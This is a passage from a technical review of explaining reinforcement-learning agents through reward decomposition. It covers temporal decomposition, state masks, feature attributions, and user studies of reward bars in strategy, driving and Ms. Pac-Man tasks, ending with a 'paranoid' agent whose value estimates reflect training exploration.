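*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* derives this double sum and applies the idea to a simulated taxi that has to pick up a passenger and reach the destination before it runs out of fuel. Traffic blocks one move in ten, and a blocked move still uses fuel. For each future step, the method predicts the probability of events such as picking up the passenger or refuelling. Multiplying each probability by the reward for that event gives the expected reward.

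With 10 units of fuel, the taxi would most likely pick up the passenger at step 4 or 5 and drop them off at step 9 or 10. With 9 units, it would refuel first and not pick up the passenger until step 18 or later. These predictions also partly show where the taxi is heading, because the events happen at known places on the map.

The predictions had very small errors on average, but some individual errors were large. The largest error in the predicted probability of a drop-off, averaged over ten training runs, was 0.12 for actions the taxi would choose and 0.44 for actions it would reject, which serve as foils.

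The method also learns its predictions of what the taxi will do separately from the taxi's Q-values, and the taxi doesn't use these predictions to choose an action. A TRD agent, by contrast, adds up the predictions in its list to choose an action, so they are part of its decision in the same way as component values.

Other methods also leave the trained agent unchanged. Kim and colleagues' simulation method divides rewards by time as well as by type. *CrystalBox*, by Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, explains controllers for computer systems after training, using future returns split by reward type.

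The drawback is the number of entries a reader has to go through. With eight reward types and 40 time steps, one comparison has 320 differences, plus eight for later rewards. An interface could show the ordinary RDX first and let users open a single bar to see its timing. The taxi experiment compared the predictions with exact values but didn't test whether people could use them.

### Which features of the state matter

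A user who sees a large crash penalty may want to know which obstacle it depends on. One option is to show a saliency map beside the reward bars. Lu and colleagues tried this in the game Gopher, where the player is a farmer who hits gophers and fills their holes. In one scene, the map for the ground component, the reward for filling holes, highlighted the scoreboard. The score changes because the farmer has filled a hole, so the map marked an effect of the reward instead of its cause.

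Causal State Distillation trains a mask for each reward type. A small network outputs the mask, which keeps the parts of the state relevant to that type and suppresses the rest. Training favours masks that meet the criteria for a good split, which are that they be sufficient, small and separate. It also discourages reliance on the displayed score.

The method has two versions. In R-Mask, the masks learn to predict the immediate reward, and the agent still computes its component values from the full state. In Q-Mask, each component value depends only on the masked state.

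Lu and colleagues use R-Mask to explain why the agent moved left (LEFT) rather than moving left and striking at the same time (LEFTFIRE):

| | Gopher | Ground | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEFT | 0.882 | 0.683 | 1.565 |
| LEFTFIRE | 0.486 | 0.730 | 1.216 |
| LEFT minus LEFTFIRE | +0.396 | −0.047 | +0.349 |

Without the gopher reward, the agent would have preferred LEFTFIRE by 0.047. But these numbers don't show where the gopher was or why waiting to strike was better.

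The masks add some of this information. One mask followed the gopher and the farmer, and the other followed the ground. Both contracted as the farmer got closer. In the next state, the agent received 0.8 points for hitting the gopher and 0.15 for filling a hole, close to the network's predictions of 0.827 and 0.199. Lu and colleagues concluded that the agent had moved left to prepare a strike that would earn both rewards.

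The masks alone cannot support this conclusion. A mask depends on the state but not on the action, so LEFT and LEFTFIRE have the same masks. The masks can show which parts of the picture are relevant to the gopher reward, but not why LEFT has the higher gopher value. Because R-Mask learns from immediate rewards, its masks may also miss features that contribute to the component value of 0.882, which includes later rewards.

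The RDX doesn't clearly support the idea of a double reward either, because the agent expected slightly more ground reward from LEFTFIRE. The conclusion is about what the agent planned to do next, so predictions split by reward type and time would test it more directly.

Lu and colleagues measured how often the agent would make the same choice if it saw only the masked state. With R-Mask, the figure was about 85% in Gopher and 66% in Ms. Pac-Man, so the masks in Ms. Pac-Man left out information that affected about a third of the choices. A version without the pressure towards small, separate masks reached 88% in Ms. Pac-Man, but its masks were dense and looked much alike. A mask that keeps the whole state would score 100% without showing which parts of the state mattered to the choice.

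Q-Mask guarantees that a component value uses only what its mask lets through, but this can lower the agent's return. In Ms. Pac-Man, its return was 19.75, compared with 27.86 for R-Mask. The researchers also tested both methods on a small grid with a monster and a treasure, where they knew which coordinates each reward depended on. There, Q-Mask's masks were much closer to the correct ones than R-Mask's, and its average return was almost the same, at 1.97 compared with 2.

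The masks show which parts of the scene matter for a given reward. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their conclusions rest on their own reading of the masks, and they leave a user study to future work.

### Linking named features to reward types

Masks suit images, but many agents receive a short list of measurements, such as height and speed. *BEERL* (Terra, Inam and Fersman, 2022) calculates how much each of these input features contributes to each reward type. A user can then ask, for example, how much a spacecraft's height adds to the component value for its position.

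These explanations quickly become long. Lunar Lander has eight state variables, and Terra and colleagues divided its reward into seven types, which gives 56 contributions for each action. They therefore extended the minimal sufficient explanation (MSX) to pairs of features and reward types. In one comparison between firing the right engine and doing nothing, four pairs, including the contribution of vertical speed to the velocity reward, were enough to outweigh the disadvantages. A second step shortened the explanation to two reward types, position and velocity.

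BEERL also separates what the network has learned about a reward type from the weight the designer gives that type. In Lunar Lander, the position reward has a weight of 100 and the side-engine reward a weight of 0.03. For the action of doing nothing, the baseline value for the side engine is about −50 before weighting and −1.5 after, while the value for position rises from about 100 to 9,995. The agent adds up the weighted values, so those are the ones that explain its choice. A user who saw only the unweighted chart could easily overestimate the importance of fuel.

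The designer can also state in advance which features should matter for each reward type. For example, angular speed should not affect the main-engine reward, because the main engine can't correct a spin. A "focus value" then measures how well the contributions match these expectations. In Lunar Lander, it was highest for position, at 0.85, and lowest for velocity, at 0.69. A low value may mean that the agent is faulty or that the designer's expectations were wrong.

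Terra and colleagues applied the method to Lunar Lander, to balancing a pole on a cart and to adjusting the tilt of a telecom antenna. *BEERL* reports that the explanations revealed biases in the reward types, which the researchers then addressed by changing the weights. This evidence is useful to developers, who can inspect dozens of contributions and retrain an agent. The evaluation didn't test users' understanding, so it doesn't show whether the extra detail would help someone who only wants to know why the agent chose an action.

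## What people learn from the explanations

Few researchers have tested whether charts of component values help readers. Their tests cover four abilities: describing how an agent works, predicting its next action, ranking its priorities and finding its faults. The evidence is best for ranking priorities and thinnest for finding faults.

Most of these studies used reward bars. None tested the RDX or the MSX in the form that Juozapaitis and colleagues proposed, so we don't know whether those charts are easier to use.

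### Fourteen decisions in a strategy game

The most detailed experiment is in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*. The researchers recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. Of the participants, 97 had played real-time strategy games for at least ten hours.

The researchers built a simple game for the study in which the agent controls a tank surrounded by four objects, such as forts, towns and other tanks, some friendly and some hostile. At each decision, the agent must attack one of them. It gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points when it or its friends suffer damage. After destroying an object, the tank moves to a new map with its remaining health. The round ends when the tank dies.

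The reward had six types, with separate types for damaging and destroying enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities. The researchers assigned each session at random to one of four groups:

- The control group saw the map, the score and the agent's actions.
- The saliency group also saw maps of which objects mattered most to the agent's estimates.
- The bars group saw reward bars for all four actions instead, 24 bars in total.
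- The last group saw both the saliency maps and the bars.

All participants saw the same 14 decisions. For each one, they predicted which object the agent would attack and gave a reason, then saw what it did along with their group's explanation. At the end, they described the agent's method in their own words.

### Describing how the agent works

The researchers scored each description on four facts, worth up to 25% each: the agent acts consistently, tries to maximise its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. They added small bonuses for finer points and made small deductions for mistakes.

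| Comparison of description scores | p-value |
|---|---|
| Both explanations, compared with neither | 0.005 |
| Everyone who saw bars, compared with everyone who did not | 0.0123 |
| Everyone who saw saliency maps, compared with everyone who did not | 0.0858 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the explanations had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The bars had a significant effect when the researchers pooled the two groups that saw them. But only the group with both explanations did significantly better than the control group.

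This is reasonable evidence that bars help people describe an agent, with two reservations. The first is that the tutorial described the bars as "the AI's prediction for the score it will receive in the future," which alone could have taught people that the agent tries to maximise its score. That fact was worth a quarter of the marks, and 36 of the 46 people who mentioned it had seen bars.

The other reservation is that people with both explanations saw more detailed saliency maps than people with saliency maps alone, so the extra detail may account for some of their advantage. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), the longer account of the experiment, describes this difference.

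The two kinds of explanation also taught people different things. Of the 15 participants who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen saliency maps. Anderson and colleagues found that participants with a background in gaming or engineering gave better descriptions in the control and saliency groups, but not in the two groups that saw bars. The bars may have partly made up for the lack of such a background, though the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

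### Predicting the next action

Prediction was a harder task because each explanation came too late to help people predict the decision it explained. To benefit, people had to apply what they had learned from earlier charts to a new map. No group's predictions improved over the 14 decisions.

Accuracy depended mostly on the situation. Nearly everyone was right about decision 5, where there was only one enemy to attack. At decisions 10 and 12, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing. Everyone in the bars group got decision 10 wrong. The researchers suspect that these people needed the saliency maps to see how much the agent's own health mattered, which reward bars don't show.

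The bars did help at decisions 3, 4 and 7, the only ones with an enemy tank on the map. Both groups that saw the bars predicted the agent's actions better there than both groups that didn't. The agent ignored enemy tanks unless there was no other enemy, but many participants expected it to defend a friendly city from a nearby tank. The reward types include forts, towns and cities but not enemy tanks, which may be why the agent had little to gain from attacking tanks. Even so, 77% of all participants got decision 4 wrong.

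Many people who saw bars predicted the agent's action by imagining the bar chart that would explain it. One wrote that an object would "provide the most damage rewards and most destruction rewards". Anderson and colleagues found that people who saw bars did this far more often than people who saw only saliency maps (p = 0.00005). This is a sensible way to predict a greedy agent's action, but the person has to guess the heights of bars that aren't on the screen yet.

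One drawback was that the bars group referred to the current map significantly less often than the other groups when explaining their predictions. Groups with bars were the most accurate at only five of the 14 decisions, including the three with tanks. The saliency group was also the most accurate at five, mostly by studying the map. So there is no good evidence that reward bars improve prediction in general, but they seem to help when the agent's choice depends on an unexpected judgement about which targets are worth more.

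### Too much to read

At decisions 6, 9 and 11, the group with both explanations made the worst predictions and the control group made the best. At decision 6, for example, the agent attacked the enemy with the lowest health. A control participant correctly predicted this for that reason alone, but a participant with both explanations chose the wrong target because they tried to combine the agent's health, the enemies' health, and the difference between friends and enemies.

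People with both explanations also took longer than the researchers had predicted by adding the extra time for each explanation alone. They ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

In a questionnaire about workload, people who saw bars reported significantly more mental effort than those who saw only saliency maps (p = 0.007), a moderate difference of about half a standard deviation. The difference can't all be attributed to the bars, because this comparison again pools people who saw only bars with people who saw both explanations.

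The RDX and MSX are meant to shorten displays like the chart of 24 bars. An RDX for one pair of actions would have had six entries, and an MSX usually fewer. A shorter chart might have reduced the effort, but it would still have left out the agent's health, which people needed at decision 10.

Some decisions needed no explanation. At four of the 14, at least 75% of the control group predicted the agent's action correctly. The researchers recommend giving explanations on demand, so that people who already understand a decision can ignore them.

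### Ranking an agent's priorities

Another way to test understanding is to train several agents with different priorities and ask people to identify them. Septon and colleagues did this with their highway simulator and with Ms. Pac-Man. In the highway task, the agents earned different numbers of points for three kinds of driving:

| Agent | Changing lanes | Speeding up | Right-most lane |
|---|---|---|---|
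| Good Citizen | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Fast and Furious | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Dazed and Confused | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Basic | 0 | 0 | 15 |

For each pair of reward types, participants said which one the agent prioritised, or that it was indifferent between them. In Ms. Pac-Man, the three agents favoured normal pills, power pills and blue ghosts respectively.

The experiment combined two kinds of explanation in a two-by-two design. Two of the four groups saw reward bars. Of these two, one saw scenes picked at random from the agent's runs and the other saw a policy summary, and the two groups without bars were split the same way. A policy summary is a selection of important scenes, in which the agent's Q-values for different actions were far apart. People without bars watched short videos of the scenes, and people with bars saw still images. After the researchers excluded participants who failed an attention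 check or finished too fast, 127 people remained for the highway task and 159 for Ms. Pac-Man.

Reward bars improved the rankings in both tasks, even though the people who saw the bars did not see the videos. In the highway task, the p-values were 0.014 with random scenes and 0.018 with important ones. In Ms. Pac-Man, both were below 0.001. Choosing important scenes helped only in Ms. Pac-Man, and only when people had no bars (p = 0.002).

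The tests were one-sided, so they could detect only an improvement. Two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values, which would still be below 0.05.

People found it harder to recognise an agent's priorities when they were closer together. The table shows how many people recognised that the Fast and Furious agent prioritised speed over lane changes, and that the ghost-hunting agent prioritised ghosts over normal pills.

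| Scenes and explanation | Speed over lane changes | Ghosts over normal pills |
|---|---|---|
| Random, no bars | 18% | 12% |
| Important, no bars | 26% | 30% |
| Random, with bars | 44% | 20% |
| Important, with bars | 55% | 31% |

Bars made more difference than important scenes on the highway, but less in Ms. Pac-Man. Septon and colleagues see this as a sign that the two methods can complement each other, although across all agents, combining them was not significantly better than showing bars with random scenes. On the ghost question, even the best group scored slightly below the 33% expected from guessing among three answers.

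People's ratings hardly reflected these differences. In the highway task, confidence and satisfaction were above neutral in every group and did not differ between groups. In Ms. Pac-Man, the three groups that saw bars or important scenes gave average ratings between 5.34 and 5.39 out of 7, compared with 4.93 for the group that saw random videos. People who saw bars ranked priorities better than people who watched videos of important scenes, but they weren't more satisfied.

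### Was the test too easy for reward bars?

Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward decomposition "may have been too suited" to their task. They raise this to explain why policy summaries added so little, but it also affects what we can conclude about the bars, because someone asked whether an agent favours pills or ghosts can often check which bar is taller. One participant wrote that the graph "clearly shows the preference for normal pills".

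The problem is worse in Ms. Pac-Man. The rewards alone didn't settle the agents' priorities, so the researchers decided which answers were correct by watching each agent's Q-values and actions over several games. People who were shown the bars could therefore see some of the same numbers the researchers had used. The highway task is the fairer test because its correct answers came from the reward settings, and its results were less clear-cut.

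The tallest bar may not show the reason for a single choice, so someone could do well in this study and still misunderstand why the car changed lanes at a particular moment.

The agents learned with HRA, which calculates each component value as if the agent will choose all later actions to maximize that reward type alone. On the highway, the bar for the right-most lane would show how much of that reward a car could get if it drove only for that reward. Such bars might reveal the designer's reward settings more clearly than accurate forecasts would, which would make ranking easier. But they would be less useful to a passenger who wants to know what the car will do. We can't tell from the study how people would have done with drQ agents, whose bars are based on the policy the agent follows.

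The highway charts also had no bar for crashes, although every agent lost 3 points for crashing. Participants could learn which kind of driving an agent favoured, but not how much risk of crashing it would accept to drive that way.

### Showing what would have happened

Reward bars don't show where an action leads. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) tried to show this with videos in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*. In each scene, they let the car take its preferred action, then reran the scene with its second-best action. In both runs, the car then followed its usual policy for a few steps. The video shows the real car in green and the alternative as a red rectangle that gradually moves away from it.

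The researchers used three of the four highway agents and the same kind of ranking task. In the first study, each of 115 people saw only one type of explanation. In the second, 49 people saw all three types, each with a different agent. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

| Explanation | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes only | 31% | Not tested |
| Videos of both outcomes | 42% | 40% |
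| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Videos and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

In both studies, the combination was significantly better than the videos or the bars alone (p < 0.001). People in the second study always saw the combination last, so practice may have helped them. Practice can't explain the first study's result, which was almost the same.

Amitai and colleagues conclude that the two explanations complement each other, because the bars show why the agent preferred an action and the videos show what happens if it takes another. However, participants who got only bars saw them just for the chosen action, while those who got bars and videos saw bars for both actions. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from comparing the two sets of bars. An extra group with both sets and no video would have shown how much.

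In the second study, 53% of participants ranked the combination last, and 57% ranked the videos first. One person called the combination "too confusing". As in the strategy game, the display that helped people most also gave them the most to take in, and a designer who relied on which display people liked would have chosen the wrong one.

The choice of scenes mattered here too. When the study was repeated with randomly chosen scenes, which were less informative, people who saw only the bars or only the videos did worse than chance, and only the combination still helped.

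### Engineers with a dashboard

Most participants so far had no training in AI. In *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems*, Metzger, Laufer and colleagues (2023) tested a dashboard called XRL-DINE with 54 software engineers, most of them students or researchers. The agent manages a web application by adding or removing servers, or by lowering a "dimmer", which speeds up responses but reduces revenue. Its reward types are user satisfaction, revenue and running costs.

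The dashboard shows the ordinary component values and also a relative version,

$$Q_c(s,a)-\min_b Q_c(s,b),$$

which subtracts the lowest value that any action has for that type. This removes the amount that all actions share, which can make a bar tall without affecting the choice. Readers can still work out the RDX from the relative bars. The dashboard also marks moments when the agent was uncertain and shows which action each reward type would have favoured.

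The engineers answered eight multiple-choice questions about the state of the system, the agent's decisions and the goals behind them. They didn't see the reward function. On average they got 76% right, compared with 21% for random guessing. A third of them answered everything correctly. The two hardest questions, which 61% and 63% of them answered correctly, were in the group about why the agent made a decision and how certain it was.

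These scores show that engineers can find information on the dashboard, but not how much the dashboard improved their understanding. Metzger and colleagues decided against a comparison group because they thought people without the dashboard would have had no realistic chance of answering the questions. Random guessing is a weak substitute for such a group, since people who saw only total Q-values and a log of the agent's actions might have answered some of the questions. Comparing their scores with the engineers' would have measured what the split into reward types adds.

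Two other details make the result less certain. Another 23 people started the questionnaire but didn't finish it, and they may have found the dashboard harder. Only 22 of those who finished answered all the control questions about the instructions correctly, and they scored slightly higher, at 82%.

Of the answers about the dashboard's usefulness, 64% were positive. Of those about its ease of use, 53% were positive and 28% were negative. Several engineers criticised the charts.

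### A harder test

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) show in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* that explanations can do badly when the answer is less obvious. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, each with a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as quickly as possible. The 100 participants saw a scene with an explanation and had to say which of the four goals the agent was pursuing, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

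| Explanation | Correct |
|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from training | 53.0% |
| Summary of expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

The summary of expected rewards from Temporal Reward Decomposition worked well for only one goal, losing a life, which people identified 50.5% of the time. The agent with that goal was the only one with negative rewards, so people could recognize it by the sign. For the other goals, people had to use the size and timing of the rewards to infer what the agent was collecting, and they did little better than chance.

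People were also too confident. They felt confident or very confident about 188 of their 400 answers based on saliency maps, but only about 24% of those 188 were right. People's ratings of how easy an explanation was to use and how well they understood it didn't predict their accuracy either. This fits the flat satisfaction ratings in the studies of reward bars and is a good reason to distrust any evaluation that relies on ratings alone.

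Towers and colleagues did not test reward bars. People would probably have done very well with them, because they could copy the answer from the labels. An agent that earns points only for dots, for example, would have a single bar labelled "dots". An equally demanding test of reward bars would need questions that people can't answer from the labels, such as what the agent will do in a new scene or which change to the rewards would alter its choice.

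People may know an agent's priorities and still be unable to use that knowledge. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) tested a different method, which alters an image of the game until the agent would choose another action. The altered images helped people identify the agents' strategies but did not help them choose the right agent for a given job. Nobody has shown that reward bars are better at helping people make that choice.

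### Eight people and a paranoid agent

The best evidence that reward bars can help ordinary users find a fault comes from an accident in the strategy game. The trained agent seemed to attack friends only when it had no other option. Yet its component values for damage to friends were often very negative even for attacks on enemies, which the researchers called "paranoia".

They traced it to decomposed SARSA, whose component values reflect the agent's exploratory moves. The agent sometimes attacked friends at random during training, and its value estimates still reflected those attacks after training.

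An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose half the objects on every map are friendly, the agent loses 100 points for hitting one, and it picks a random target 10% of the time, as it did at the end of training. It then hits a friend by accident in 5% of decisions and loses an average of 5 points per decision. With the game's discount factor of 0.9, the expected loss over all later decisions can reach $5\times(0.9+0.9^2+\dots)=45$ points. For an attack on an enemy, the bar showing damage to friends would be at −45, although the trained agent would never hit a friend.

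The error can also affect the agent's choices. If one attack leaves the tank alive for one more decision and another leaves it alive for five, the expected accidental losses are 4.5 and 18.4 points. The safer attack starts about 14 points behind because the expected losses include mistakes the agent won't actually make, and a longer life adds more of them. The participant with the highest description score noticed something like this, writing that the agent had come to give a positive value to its own destruction because it worried so much about its allies.

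There was little sign in CliffWorld that SARSA's exploration mattered in practice, but its effect is clearer in this game. Some of the expected loss may still have been correct. One of the participants who noticed the paranoia suggested that the agent feared a map with four friendly forts. On such a map, even a greedy agent would have to attack a friend. The researchers didn't measure how much of the expected loss came from exploration, which they could have done by freezing the trained policy and relearning its component values.

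Only eight people described the paranoia, and all eight were in the two groups that saw reward bars. If the bars had made no difference, the chance of this would have been about 0.3%. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the researchers picked this observation from 18 categories after seeing the answers. The link still makes sense, because the fault was in the component values, which people without bars could not see.

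The same result shows how hard it is to spot an agent's fault from a chart. Around 60 people saw the bars at all 14 decisions, and about seven in eight of them didn't mention the paranoia. Even the researchers had to investigate to find its cause.

Developers have had more success. Juozapaitis and colleagues used component values to find the imaginary gold in CliffWorld, and MacGlashan and colleagues used them to find an input that their Lunar Lander agent was missing. These researchers knew the tasks well and could run further tests, so their results don't show what a typical user would find. The engineers who used XRL-DINE might have provided that evidence, but none of their eight questions required finding an error. A direct test would be to plant faults in some agents, give one group component values and another only total Q-values, and count the faults and false alarms each group reports.
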